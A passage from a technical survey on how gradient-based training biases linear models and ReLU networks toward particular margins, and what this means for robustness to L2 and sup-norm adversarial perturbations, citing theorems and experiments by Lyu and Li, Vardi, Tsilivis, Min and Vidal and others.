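Adversarial training against L2 attacks converges to the same classifier as ordinary training, but can do so much faster. If ε is just below the largest L2 margin γ, the worst-case outputs grow only at the rate γ − ε per unit length of w. The weights must then grow much longer to reduce the loss, while the part of w perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded. By choosing ε according to the planned number of steps T, Li and colleagues reduce the error in direction, measured as 1 minus the cosine, to order 1/√T up to logarithms. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient steps on adversarial examples reach a large margin in polynomially many iterations, where clean training may need exponentially many. Fully refitting the model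 to the adversarial examples with an arbitrary loss minimizer, instead of taking gradient steps, may also take exponentially many rounds.

For sup-norm attacks of fixed size, the guarantees are much weaker. Li and colleagues bounded the error in direction by a multiple of 1/√log t, and required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* later proved convergence to the same limit for the logistic loss with any constant step size, and improved the rate to (log log t)/log t.

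The paper also uses the signed inputs (½, ¼) and (½, ½) with ε = ¼ to show that this rate is the best possible. The attack exactly cancels the second coordinate of the first example, so only the second example increases the second weight. As that weight grows, the second example contributes less to the gradient. The first weight grows like 4 log t and the second like 4 log log t. The ratio of the second weight to the first tends to zero, but by this estimate it is still about 0.12 after 10¹² steps.

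The one-point example has the same difficulty at ε = 0.01. At w = 0 no perturbation changes the output, so the first step uses the clean point and gives weight to all 10,001 coordinates. After that, the attack exactly cancels the gradient on the weak weights, so they stay fixed while the strong weight grows logarithmically. With the exponential loss and a step size of 0.1, the sup-norm margin takes about 170,000 steps to reach 0.5. At ε = 0.011, the attack drives the weak weights back to about zero within roughly 20 steps.

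Once such a weight is near zero, a discrete step can overshoot, because the L1 term pushes the weight toward zero with the same force however small it is. The weight then keeps changing sign. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* uses this to build a hard case for every number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2. Each case is a single data point with one coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ coordinates of 1/(4T²). Whatever the step size, the adversarial loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on ε, and if training continues, the loss increases infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually decreases at every step. The construction rules out a uniform guarantee but is weaker evidence of trouble in practice, since for ε = 0.5 it needs over 4 billion coordinates.

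### Which norm generalizes better under attack

These results concern the training points. For new points, Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error under sup-norm attack. They assume that a linear teacher w* labels the data and that no attack of size ε changes its predictions. (Their proof also needs w* to have worst-case outputs of at least 1, which fixes its scale.) For classifiers that maximize the smallest worst-case output relative to the L1 or the L2 norm, the bounds on n examples are proportional to

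L1: (maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖∞ ‖w*‖₁ √(2 log 2d) + ε‖w*‖₁) / √n,

L2: (maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂ ‖w*‖₂ + ε√d ‖w*‖₂) / √n,

apart from a term common to both. The first part of each bound is present without an attack, and the second is the price of robustness. For a dense teacher, whose entries are all of similar size, √d‖w*‖₂ is about the same as ‖w*‖₁, and the price is similar for both. For a teacher with only k nonzero entries, the L2 price is larger by a factor of √(d/k), or about 11 when d = 512 and k = 4.

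The table gives the size of each bound, leaving out constants and the factor 1/√n, for vectors whose nonzero entries are of order 1.

| Teacher | Inputs | L1 bound | L2 bound | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | L2 slightly better without attacks, similar with them |
| k nonzero entries | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | L1 better with and without attacks |
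| Dense | k nonzero entries | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | L2 better with and without attacks |
| k nonzero entries | k nonzero entries | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) | Similar without attacks, L1 better with them |

In the third case, a small L2 norm is the better choice even against sup-norm attacks. The teacher depends on all its coordinates, so favoring few nonzero weights does not help, and the inputs are sparse, so their small Euclidean length keeps the L2 bound low. The last case isolates the effect of the attack because the two bounds are close at ε = 0 and separate as soon as ε is positive.

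The bounds are useful only for such comparisons. With a dense teacher and dense inputs in 512 dimensions, they stay above 1 until there are at least tens of thousands of examples, and bounds above 1 don't constrain the actual error.

### Simulations with three training methods

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They trained plain linear weights by coordinate descent and by gradient descent, and depth-2 diagonal networks by gradient descent from very small starting values. For each data set, they estimated ε* by running coordinate descent on clean data for 100,000 iterations, then trained against sup-norm attacks of size ε*/4. Each run stopped at a training loss of 0.001 or after a maximum number of iterations. They report the robust generalization gap, which is accuracy under attack on the training set minus accuracy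 under attack on new points.

With a sparse teacher and dense inputs, adversarial training widened the lead that coordinate descent and the diagonal network already had over gradient descent. With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the three methods had been about equal after ordinary training, but under adversarial training the gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger when there was little training data. This was more surprising, because the bounds had suggested similar results for the L1 and L2 norms in this setting.

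Since all methods classified every attacked training point correctly in this case, the difference comes entirely from errors on new points. The training attack was also weak by one measure. On normally distributed data with a random dense teacher, the Euclidean max-margin classifier points in a random direction, and at d = 512 it loses at most a factor of about 2.6 in sup-norm margin on average, so it typically withstands ε*/4 on the training set even without adversarial training. The dependence on the amount of data is harder to interpret because ε* tends to fall as examples are added, so training on fewer examples also meant stronger attacks.

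Coordinate descent's advantage grew as ε rose from zero to ε*/4 and disappeared near ε*, where all the methods have the same candidates. It was absent for some attacks when the teacher was dense and the inputs were sparse, as the third case in the table predicts. On dense data with ε = ε*/2, coordinate descent, whose norm better matches the attack, generalized better than gradient descent to attacked points but worse to clean ones. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared training methods on neural networks, for which no such exact description of the limit is available.

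Vilucchio and colleagues split the error under attack into mistakes on clean points and correct predictions that the attack overturns. With few examples, the L1 penalty beats the L2 penalty because the attack overturns fewer correct predictions. As the ratio of examples to coordinates goes to zero, this part of the error also goes to zero under the L1 penalty, but not under the L2 penalty.

### Stopping short of the robust max-margin solution

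Under adversarial training, the classifier that gradient descent converges to may be worse than one it reached earlier in training. In the experiments by Donhauser and colleagues described above, the error on new points rose when training continued after the classifier had fitted every perturbed example.

Label noise does not explain why an L2 penalty gives a lower error under attack than the robust max-margin solution. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and a sup-norm perturbation of 0.1 can carry about 8% of the points across the true boundary, so some perturbed examples have the wrong label. But when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that leave the first coordinate unchanged, which keeps every label correct, the L2 penalty still gave the lower error under attack.

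They also derived exact limits for the errors as n and d grow in proportion and the attack size shrinks like 1/√d. In numerical evaluations of these limits, a positive L2 penalty gives the same benefit. The evidence for early stopping comes only from simulations.

Flipping some of the training labels had a similar effect. With enough wrong labels, no classifier fits all the perturbed points, so training without a penalty cannot reach a robust max-margin solution. The trained classifier's error on new points under attack fell as a result. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend flipping labels, since a well-chosen L2 penalty always did better, but the result fits their conjecture that the harm comes from maximizing the smallest worst-case output instead of the average one.

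### Attacks that push weight off the signal

The L1 norm in the mixture helps on sparse data because it penalizes weight spread over many noise coordinates. Training against attacks other than sup-norm perturbations can instead raise the error under attack. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study data with one signal coordinate and Gaussian noise in the rest, and attacks that change only the signal coordinate. They prove that when there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, training with a larger attack gives the robust max-margin solution a higher error under attack. The same holds for L1 attacks smaller than the signal, because the best L1 attack puts its whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight.

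An L1 attack adds a multiple of ‖w‖∞ to the norm that gradient descent minimizes, and the signal weight determines ‖w‖∞. In the earlier data set, which has 100 examples, a signal of 1 and 10,000 noise coordinates of standard deviation 0.1, ordinary training makes the signal weight about as large as the Euclidean length of all the noise weights together. Training against an L1 attack of size 0.6 reduces it to 40% of that length. The error on new points under an attack of the same size is then about 5.5%, compared with 0.003% after ordinary training.

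## Margin in weight space and distance in input space for ReLU and other homogeneous networks

For a linear classifier, the size of the weights determines the distance from the training points to the decision boundary. When gradient descent trains a neural network with nonlinear units, it also favours a small norm, but this is the norm of all the parameters together, and it gives only a lower bound on that distance. On some data, the network with the smallest parameter norm is far less robust than others that fit equally well.

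### The margin theorem

The most common nonlinear unit is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z). A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ relu(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m relu(w_m·x + b_m).

Multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the output by c², so this network is homogeneous with L = 2. A deeper ReLU network with offsets only in its first layer is also homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers. Vardi notes that skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, break homogeneity.

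Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define the normalized margin as the smallest signed output yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by ‖θ‖₂^L, where θ is the vector of all parameters. For a linear classifier without an offset, this is the L2 margin. They prove that every limiting direction of θ is a KKT point of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖₂ while keeping every signed output at 1 or more. This is the main part of the theorem applied earlier to diagonal networks. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction of θ converges. The theorem applies once the total exponential loss is below 1, or the total logistic loss is below log 2. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases.

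The proof that the margin never decreases is short. Let ρ be the length of θ and, as before, let A be log(1/loss). The smoothed margin is A/ρ^L. No single term exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) exceeds the loss, so every signed output qᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) is at least A. By homogeneity, moving θ straight outward raises qᵢ at the rate Lqᵢ/ρ, so the outward speed of gradient flow is

dρ/dt = (L/ρ) Σ qᵢ exp(−qᵢ) ≥ L × A × loss / ρ.

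The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of θ, which is at least (dρ/dt)². Therefore

(dA/dt)/A ≥ (dρ/dt)² / (A × loss) ≥ L (dρ/dt)/ρ.

The right side is the relative growth rate of ρ^L, so A grows at least as fast in relative terms. Any sideways motion of θ strictly increases the smoothed margin. That margin is bounded above, so the sideways motion must die out, leaving a direction in which the gradient points straight outward. Lyu and Li show that such directions satisfy the KKT conditions.

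The theorem applies to networks of any width and to any starting point from which training reaches a low enough loss. For ReLU networks, it applies only to gradient flow, because the finite-step version requires a smooth network. It does not determine which KKT point training reaches.

### KKT points that are not optimal

For linear classifiers, any solution that satisfies the KKT conditions has the maximum margin. Vardi and colleagues show that this may not hold for a ReLU network with two neurons and no offsets. The training points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on both points, while the second is inactive on both. The second neuron then has no gradient and never changes. After rescaling, training ends at w₁ = (0, 2) and a₁ = 2, with a squared parameter norm of 8.

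A network with one neuron pointing at each example needs a squared parameter length of only 3.9. It is also more robust, since its output reaches zero only when an example moves an L2 distance of 1.03. The trained network uses only the second coordinate, so its output reaches zero when an example moves down by 0.25. As the two examples approach opposite directions, the ratio between the two networks' parameter lengths grows without limit.

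The bad start has a positive probability under the usual random initializations. If the initial weights point in uniformly random directions, it happens about 0.6% of the time for this pair of points, counting both ways of assigning the two neurons to their roles. Such failures can also occur without inactive neurons. Vardi and colleagues construct a four-neuron example in which every neuron ends with nonzero weights but the limit is not even a local optimum. However, they prove that a KKT point reached by a two-layer ReLU network is a local optimum, though not necessarily the global one, if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training point.

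### One theorem, several margins

Even the global optimum is defined by the length of θ, and how that length relates to the distance between inputs and the boundary depends on the architecture. Linear networks show this most clearly because they all compute f(x) = w·x.

| Architecture | What the smallest parameter norm minimizes | Margin it maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | ‖w‖₂ | L2 |
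| Diagonal, depth 2 | ‖w‖₁ | Sup-norm |
| Diagonal, depth 3 | Sum of \|wⱼ\|^(2/3) | None that comes from a norm |

The entries in the middle column follow from finding the parameters with the smallest norm that produce w, as derived earlier for diagonal networks. For fully connected linear networks, Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow always reaches the global optimum of the parameter problem.

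The earlier example with signed inputs (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4) proves the last entry. The depth-3 penalty selects the weights (0, 0, 2.5) over (1, 1, 0). If the selected weights had the largest margin in some norm, the dual norm of (0, 0, 2.5) would be at most that of (1, 1, 0), which is at most the sum of the dual norms of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The penalty treats all coordinates alike, so the same bound must hold whichever coordinate the two inputs share. If they share the coordinate whose unit vector has the largest dual norm, N, then 2.5N would be at most 2N, which is impossible.

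### A one-way bound for two-layer ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, the parameter norm limits how quickly the output can change. If x moves by δ, the input to neuron j changes by w_j·δ, which is at most ‖w_j‖₂‖δ‖₂ in size, and the ReLU never enlarges a change. The output therefore changes by at most S‖δ‖₂, where

S = |a₁|‖w₁‖₂ + … + |a_m|‖w_m‖₂.

A training point whose signed output is at least 1 is therefore at least 1/S from the boundary in L2 distance. The same argument works for the sup-norm, with ‖w_j‖₁ in place of ‖w_j‖₂.

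Without offsets, the squared norm of the parameters is at least 2S, because a_j² + ‖w_j‖₂² ≥ 2|a_j|‖w_j‖₂ for each neuron, with equality when |a_j| = ‖w_j‖₂. Gradient flow keeps each difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖₂² constant, so |a_j| and ‖w_j‖₂ balance in the limit as the parameters grow. Minimizing the parameter norm therefore maximizes 1/S. Lyu and Li mention a similar bound for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth and suggest that longer training may improve robustness to L2 perturbations.

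Raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the distance. S adds up the neurons as if all of them were active at every input and could all change the output in the same direction. If each neuron is active only in its own small region, S can be large while the output changes slowly around every training point.

The guaranteed distance is smaller for sup-norm attacks, only 1/(√d S), because ‖w_j‖₁ can be as large as √d‖w_j‖₂. As in fully connected linear networks, aligning the weight vectors with the coordinate axes also does not reduce the parameter norm if their Euclidean lengths stay the same.

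### Fifty orthogonal points

Let the training inputs be the 50 unit vectors along the axes of a 50-dimensional space, with label +1 for the first 25 and −1 for the rest. Points from opposite classes are √2 apart in the L2 norm and 1 apart in the sup-norm. So no classifier can keep every point more than 0.707 from its boundary in the L2 norm, or more than 0.5 in the sup-norm.

The table compares three networks that give every point a signed output of exactly 1. With offsets included, the sum S for a network is the sum of |a_j|√(‖w_j‖₂² + b_j²) over its neurons. It equals half the smallest squared parameter length that can be reached by rescaling those neurons without changing the function.

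| Network | Cost | L2 distance to the boundary | Sup-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each summing the coordinates of one class | 10 | 0.141 | 0.02 |
| 50 neurons, each responding to one coordinate | 50 | 0.196 | 0.038 |
| 50 neurons, each responding to one coordinate above ½ | 112 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first network computes relu(x₁ + … + x₂₅) − relu(x₂₆ + … + x₅₀). Each weight vector has 25 entries of 1, so its L2 length is 5. Lowering the first 25 coordinates of a positive point by 0.02 and raising the other 25 by 0.02 makes both sums 0.5, so the output is zero. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.141.

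In the third network, neuron i contributes 2 relu(xᵢ − ½), with the sign of its label. The magnitude of its output weight times the norm of its input weights and bias is 2√(1 + ¼) ≈ 2.24. A small perturbation of a training point affects only that point's own neuron, because all the others are far below their thresholds. The output reaches zero only when the point's coordinate falls to ½. The lower bound 1/S ranks the networks in the wrong order. It is 0.1 for the first network and 0.01 for the third, where it is one-fiftieth of the true distance.

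The fragile network's weights have a small total length because one neuron can respond to many orthogonal points. A single weight vector that gives an output of 1 on each of 25 such points has length 5, while 25 separate vectors have a total length of 25. Thresholds increase the required length further, since the output must then climb from 0 to 1 over half the distance.

Two neurons with offsets can reduce the cost further, to about 7.14, if each has weights of 0.51 on its own class and −0.49 on the other, with an offset of 0.49. No two-layer ReLU network of any width has a lower cost. For any neuron, the sum of its responses to one class minus the sum of its responses to the other is at most 7.003 times the length of the vector formed by its weights and offset. The network's signed outputs must add up to at least 50, so the cost is at least 50/7.003 ≈ 7.14. The optimum has the same distances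 as the first network in the table, 0.141 and 0.02.

Near the training points, this optimal network makes the same predictions as the Euclidean max-margin linear classifier, whose weights are +1 on the first class and −1 on the second. That classifier also has the smallest possible L1 norm here, so no linear classifier has a sup-norm margin larger than 0.02. The mismatch between the L2 norm and the sup-norm therefore does not cause the network's fragility in this example. The network is fragile because minimizing the parameter norm leads to a few shared neurons rather than many separate ones. With n points, its L2 and sup-norm distances to the decision boundary shrink like 1/√n and 1/n, while those of the network with thresholds stay at 0.5.

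The sup-norm distances still depend on the choice of axes. If we replace the 50 points with 50 orthogonal vectors in 64 dimensions whose entries are all ±⅛, and rotate the networks to match, the weight norms and L2 distances do not change. But the sup-norm distance of the network with thresholds falls from 0.5 to 0.0625, while that of the two summing neurons stays at about 0.02.

These comparisons show that a small parameter norm can favour a fragile network, but not that training finds that network, because the margin theorem guarantees only a KKT point.

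### Training that leads to fragile ReLU networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), avoid this difficulty by proving that every KKT point is fragile. They consider n nearly orthogonal training points of length √d, with a fixed fraction in each class. They require n to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two points, so 50 exactly orthogonal points need at least 149 dimensions. The same direction, Σ yᵢxᵢ, then works for every training point. Moving a point against its label along this direction, by an L2 distance of order √(d/n), flips its prediction. The result holds for two-layer networks of any width, although a network with one thresholded neuron per point would withstand perturbations of order √d. In the proof, the move does not increase the contribution of the neurons that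 support the correct label, and it increases the opposing contribution by at least 2, which takes the signed output from 1 to −1 or below.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem's limit on the number of points. They drew up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single small perturbation flipped the classification of every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of each training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons had almost no effect. For the largest training sets, though, it is unclear whether a more robust network of the same size exists, because the construction of the robust network needs one neuron per example and these networks had 1,000 neurons for as many as 31,600 examples.

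Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new points and to training sets larger than the dimension. Their data form k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. With somewhat more than k examples, every KKT point classifies almost all new points correctly. But when each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation with L2 length of order √(d/k), built from the cluster centres alone, flips almost all of those predictions. A different network, with one thresholded neuron per cluster, withstands perturbations of length √d/8. For exactly orthogonal centres, the largest L2 margin of any linear classifier on the centres is √(d/k). The trained ReLU network is therefore no more robust than a linear classifier, up to a constant factor, even though ReLU networks can represent much more robust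 functions.

The conditions of this theorem are demanding. If the centres are orthogonal and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, which makes each cluster about as wide as its centre's distance from the origin, 50 clusters require about 1.8 billion dimensions. If the standard deviation is instead 1/√d, about 20,000 dimensions are enough.

Both theorems measure perturbations in the L2 norm but also have consequences for sup-norm attacks. A sup-norm perturbation of size ε has L2 length at most ε√d, so a network that withstands L2 perturbations of length √d/8 also withstands sup-norm perturbations of size ⅛. If the perturbation that flips the trained network's predictions is spread evenly over the coordinates, it changes each by an amount of order 1/√k, which is far less than ⅛ when there are many clusters.

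These proofs rely on the endpoint of training and do not describe what the neurons compute. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead follows gradient descent for a finite number of steps on similar clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. It trains only the first layer, from small random weights, and proves that each hidden neuron comes close to an average of cluster centres with nearly equal weights. Neurons like this made the first network in the 50-point example fragile, and the trained network again fails at an L2 distance of order √(d/k). Training the network to predict each example's cluster, and deriving the class from that prediction, raises this distance to order √d, the best possible. The architecture can therefore learn separate features under ordinary training, but it does not do so from the two class labels alone.

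### Activations that favour separate neurons

A change in the activation can have a similar effect without extra labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace each ReLU neuron by

a relu(w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU neuron's output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs not closely aligned with w. With p = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU neuron.

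On the 50-point example, with no thresholds in either network, this change reverses which network has the smaller parameter norm. A neuron that sums one class has a cosine of 1/5 with each point in that class, so it needs |a|‖w‖₂ = 5^p to output 1 on those points. A neuron for a single point needs |a|‖w‖₂ = 1 for every p.

| Power p | Cost of two summing neurons | Cost of 50 separate neurons | L2 distance with separate neurons | Sup-norm distance with separate neurons |
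|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0.196 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.707 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 250 | 50 | 0.707 | 0.255 |

The summing neurons give distances of 0.141 and 0.02 for every p. Above p = 2, the separate neurons need a smaller weight norm and are more robust, and their L2 distance is the largest possible.

The same threshold appears early in training, while the weights are still tiny and only their directions change. Each cluster of the neuron's own class then pulls on it with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1). If a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two orthogonal centres, the two pulls are equal for p = 1, and the neuron turns toward the average of the centres. For p = 2 the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the neuron's current direction, so it does not turn. For p = 3 the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, and the neuron turns toward the closer centre. Min and Vidal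 prove a version of this for small initial weights and training data that consist of the cluster centres.

They proved in the same paper that, on K Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, a classifier with one such neuron per cluster withstands L2 perturbations of almost 0.707, while the class-averaging ReLU classifier fails just above 1/√K. They conjectured, but did not prove, that training finds these two classifiers. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 1 learned the two class averages and networks with p = 3 learned all ten centres. When they trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, larger powers gave higher accuracy under sup-norm attacks. The neurons did not learn the individual digits, however, so the theory does not fully explain that gain.

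*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved the conjecture for p > 2 under certain conditions. When the data come from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with tight clusters in high dimension, gradient flow finds a classifier that withstands L2 perturbations of size up to nearly 0.707, without training on adversarial examples. No classifier can do substantially better, because clusters from opposite classes lie close to parallel planes √2 apart.

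The theorem uses the squared loss, so it does not rely on the margin theorem, and it guarantees robustness only during a finite stretch of training. The initial weights must be of order α^(8K), up to logarithmic factors, where α bounds the spread of the clusters. For α = 0.1 and K = 10, this is 10⁻⁸⁰. Every cluster also needs a neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to the other clusters of its class, which random weights in high dimension do not provide. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent still reached the robust classifier from random starts. With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with the smooth activation tanh, and logistic regression fell well short of it.

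## How far the explanation reaches in trained neural networks

Training length and optimizer choice both affect the robustness of trained neural networks, but not always in the direction the linear theory predicts. Some of the fragility also appears under L2 attacks, and a mismatch between L2 and the sup-norm cannot explain that part.

### Training far past zero error

Under the margin theorem for homogeneous networks, the normalized margin keeps rising after a network fits all its training examples, which raises a lower bound on the L2 distance to the boundary. Lyu and Li tested whether the distance itself also rises. They trained a homogeneous four-layer network on MNIST's handwritten digits. The network was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the image. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.

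With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data (epochs). They therefore also trained with a learning rate that rises as the loss falls, and saved the network at five points:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
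| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 11.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.1% |

All five networks classify every training image correctly. Under L2 attacks on the training images, each network was more robust than the one before it, and the last was always clearly more robust than the first. For some perturbations longer than about 0.3, though, the last network had little or no advantage over the middle three. On test images, the five were almost indistinguishable for perturbations below 0.2 but differed for larger ones.

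The normalized margin grew 21-fold, but robustness increased by less. Lyu and Li suggest that the network may also have become more sensitive to its input for a given parameter norm, which would weaken the lower bound. Their experiment supports training longer to gain some L2 robustness, but they did not test robustness in the sup-norm.

### Two neurons and two training points

Fixed learning rates can make the approach to the best margin extremely slow even in a tiny network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the network

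f(x) = relu(w₁x + b₁) − relu(w₂x + b₂)

on two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The best boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both points. They prove that once the average exponential loss is below ½, gradient descent with a fixed step size η of at most 0.5 converges to this boundary. For almost all starting values, however, the gap to the best margin shrinks only like 1/ln t.

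In linear models the same rate follows from the logarithmic growth of the weights. That growth alone does not settle the question here, because the offsets could move the boundary quickly. Smorodinsky and colleagues therefore track the weights and offsets together. Training reaches a stage in which the first neuron is active only on the positive point and the second only on the negative one. Let u₁ = w₁ + b₁ and u₂ = b₂ − w₂ be the neurons' outputs on those points. Each step then adds the same amount, (η/2)exp(−u₁), to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. In the same way, w₂ + b₂ stays constant. The neuron with the smaller output takes larger steps, so u₁ and u₂ approach each other. The boundary lies at

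x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

As u₁ − u₂ goes to zero, the numerator approaches half the sum of the two conserved quantities, which is nonzero for almost all starting values. The denominator grows like ln t.

He initialization, a common way to choose starting values, sets the offsets to zero and draws the weights from a normal distribution, here with variance 2. If w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, the boundary starts at exactly 0, and training moves it away before slowly bringing it back. For starting weights of 2.8 and −0.25, gradient flow gives these margins:

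| Step size × number of steps | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 10⁶ | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 0.96 |

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that if η is at most 0.3, then with constant probability under He initialization, x* is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) for all t ≥ 7/η. Their proof covers starting values of w₁ between 2.7 and 3 and of w₂ between −0.5 and 0, which make up only about 0.15% of random draws. The bound never exceeds 0.024.

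In their simulations, 2,368 of 10,000 runs from He initialization fitted both points. In about 10% of these successful runs, the numerator approaches a value of 1 or more, so coming within 0.01 of the best margin would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. But the distribution they derive for the numerator has a median of about 0.38. A run with that value is within about 5% of the best margin once the step size times the number of steps reaches 1,000, so the slow rate mostly affects the last few percent of the margin.

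The input has only one coordinate, so the L1, L2 and sup-norm distances are identical and no norm mismatch is possible. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, since the same dynamics could arise in part of the network, but they have not proved this. They also warn that increasing the step size as the loss falls, as in Lyu and Li's faster runs, can make gradient descent overshoot and permanently switch off ReLU neurons.

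### Sign descent and gradient descent under adversarial training

For linear models, sign gradient descent favours a large L1 margin, so it should produce classifiers that are less robust to sup-norm attacks than those produced by gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues compared the two methods by adversarially training neural networks against sup-norm attacks. Coordinate descent would have been the natural choice for defending against these attacks, but the researchers found it hard to run with large perturbations and to scale to large models.

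The first experiments used ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no offsets, trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart on random subsets of MNIST. Without perturbations, gradient descent and sign descent generalized about equally well. With ε = 0.2, sign descent had a higher accuracy on attacked test images, by 4.11 percentage points on average over three random seeds, although both methods classified every attacked training image correctly. Gradient descent, but not sign descent, also showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training.

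The linear theory predicts the opposite order. In the general form of the bounds that Tsilivis and colleagues use, the term for robustness against sup-norm attacks is proportional to √d‖w*‖₂ for gradient descent and to d‖w*‖∞ for sign descent, and the second is never smaller. Adding a second linear layer would not change this, because two fully connected linear layers with k hidden units and no parameter larger than M in absolute value can produce exactly the weight vectors with ‖w‖∞ ≤ kM². Keeping the largest parameter small therefore still favours a large L1 margin. The ReLUs, the training path or the particular data must account for the reversal.

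Gradient descent did better than sign descent in convolutional networks with offsets, trained on all ten digits. Its lead tended to grow with larger attacks and fewer training images. The linear theory predicts the same order, but it does not explain this result, because sharing filters and adding offsets can change which functions a small parameter norm favours. Tsilivis and colleagues note that even for a linear model on fixed nonlinear features, computing the relevant margin requires further assumptions about the features.

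They also had no theorem for sign descent on nonlinear networks. They expected it to maximize a margin in its own norm, but called this a leap of faith. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rich and the Simple* that a 2024 paper by Tsilivis and others has since shown convergence to KKT points of such a margin problem for homogeneous networks. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues point out that these points may not be unique and that the result does not describe the decision boundary.

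Their analysis suggests how sign descent could do better in a ReLU network. The data form one negative cluster and two positive clusters in the plane, and the best boundary between the classes is bent. In an idealized model with unlimited data and a linear loss, gradient flow points every neuron along the first axis and produces a straight boundary. Sign descent also points neurons along two diagonals and produces a bent boundary, which has lower error under suitable conditions on the clusters. The same difference might have helped sign descent on the digits 2 and 7, but neither study tested this.

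### The bias of Adam

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam and similar methods as ubiquitous in training deep networks, and as especially useful for large language models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by

learning rate × average gradient / (√average squared gradient + c),

where c is a small stability constant. If c is negligible and the gradient changes slowly, the fraction is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent.

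Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam with c = 0 has the same limit as sign descent for linear classifiers. The L1 margin, which they call the L∞ margin, approaches its maximum. The theorem assumes that every step uses the full training set, that the learning rate decays to zero but has an infinite sum, that no coordinate of the first gradient is zero, and that the average of the squared gradients has at least as long a memory as the average of the gradients.

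Adam converges to its limit much faster than gradient descent does. It divides by the size of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink as the gradient does, and the weights grow roughly with the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate decays like t^(−a), the upper bound on the margin gap shrinks like t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and like t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. The best guaranteed rate is therefore close to t^(−1/3), and only a = 1 gives the logarithmic rate.

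When c is positive, the gradients eventually become much smaller than c, so Adam acts like gradient descent and approaches the Euclidean max-margin classifier. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* shows that, for a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps of order log(1/c)^(1/(1−a)). With a = ½ and PyTorch's default c = 10⁻⁸, this is about 340 steps, up to a constant factor.

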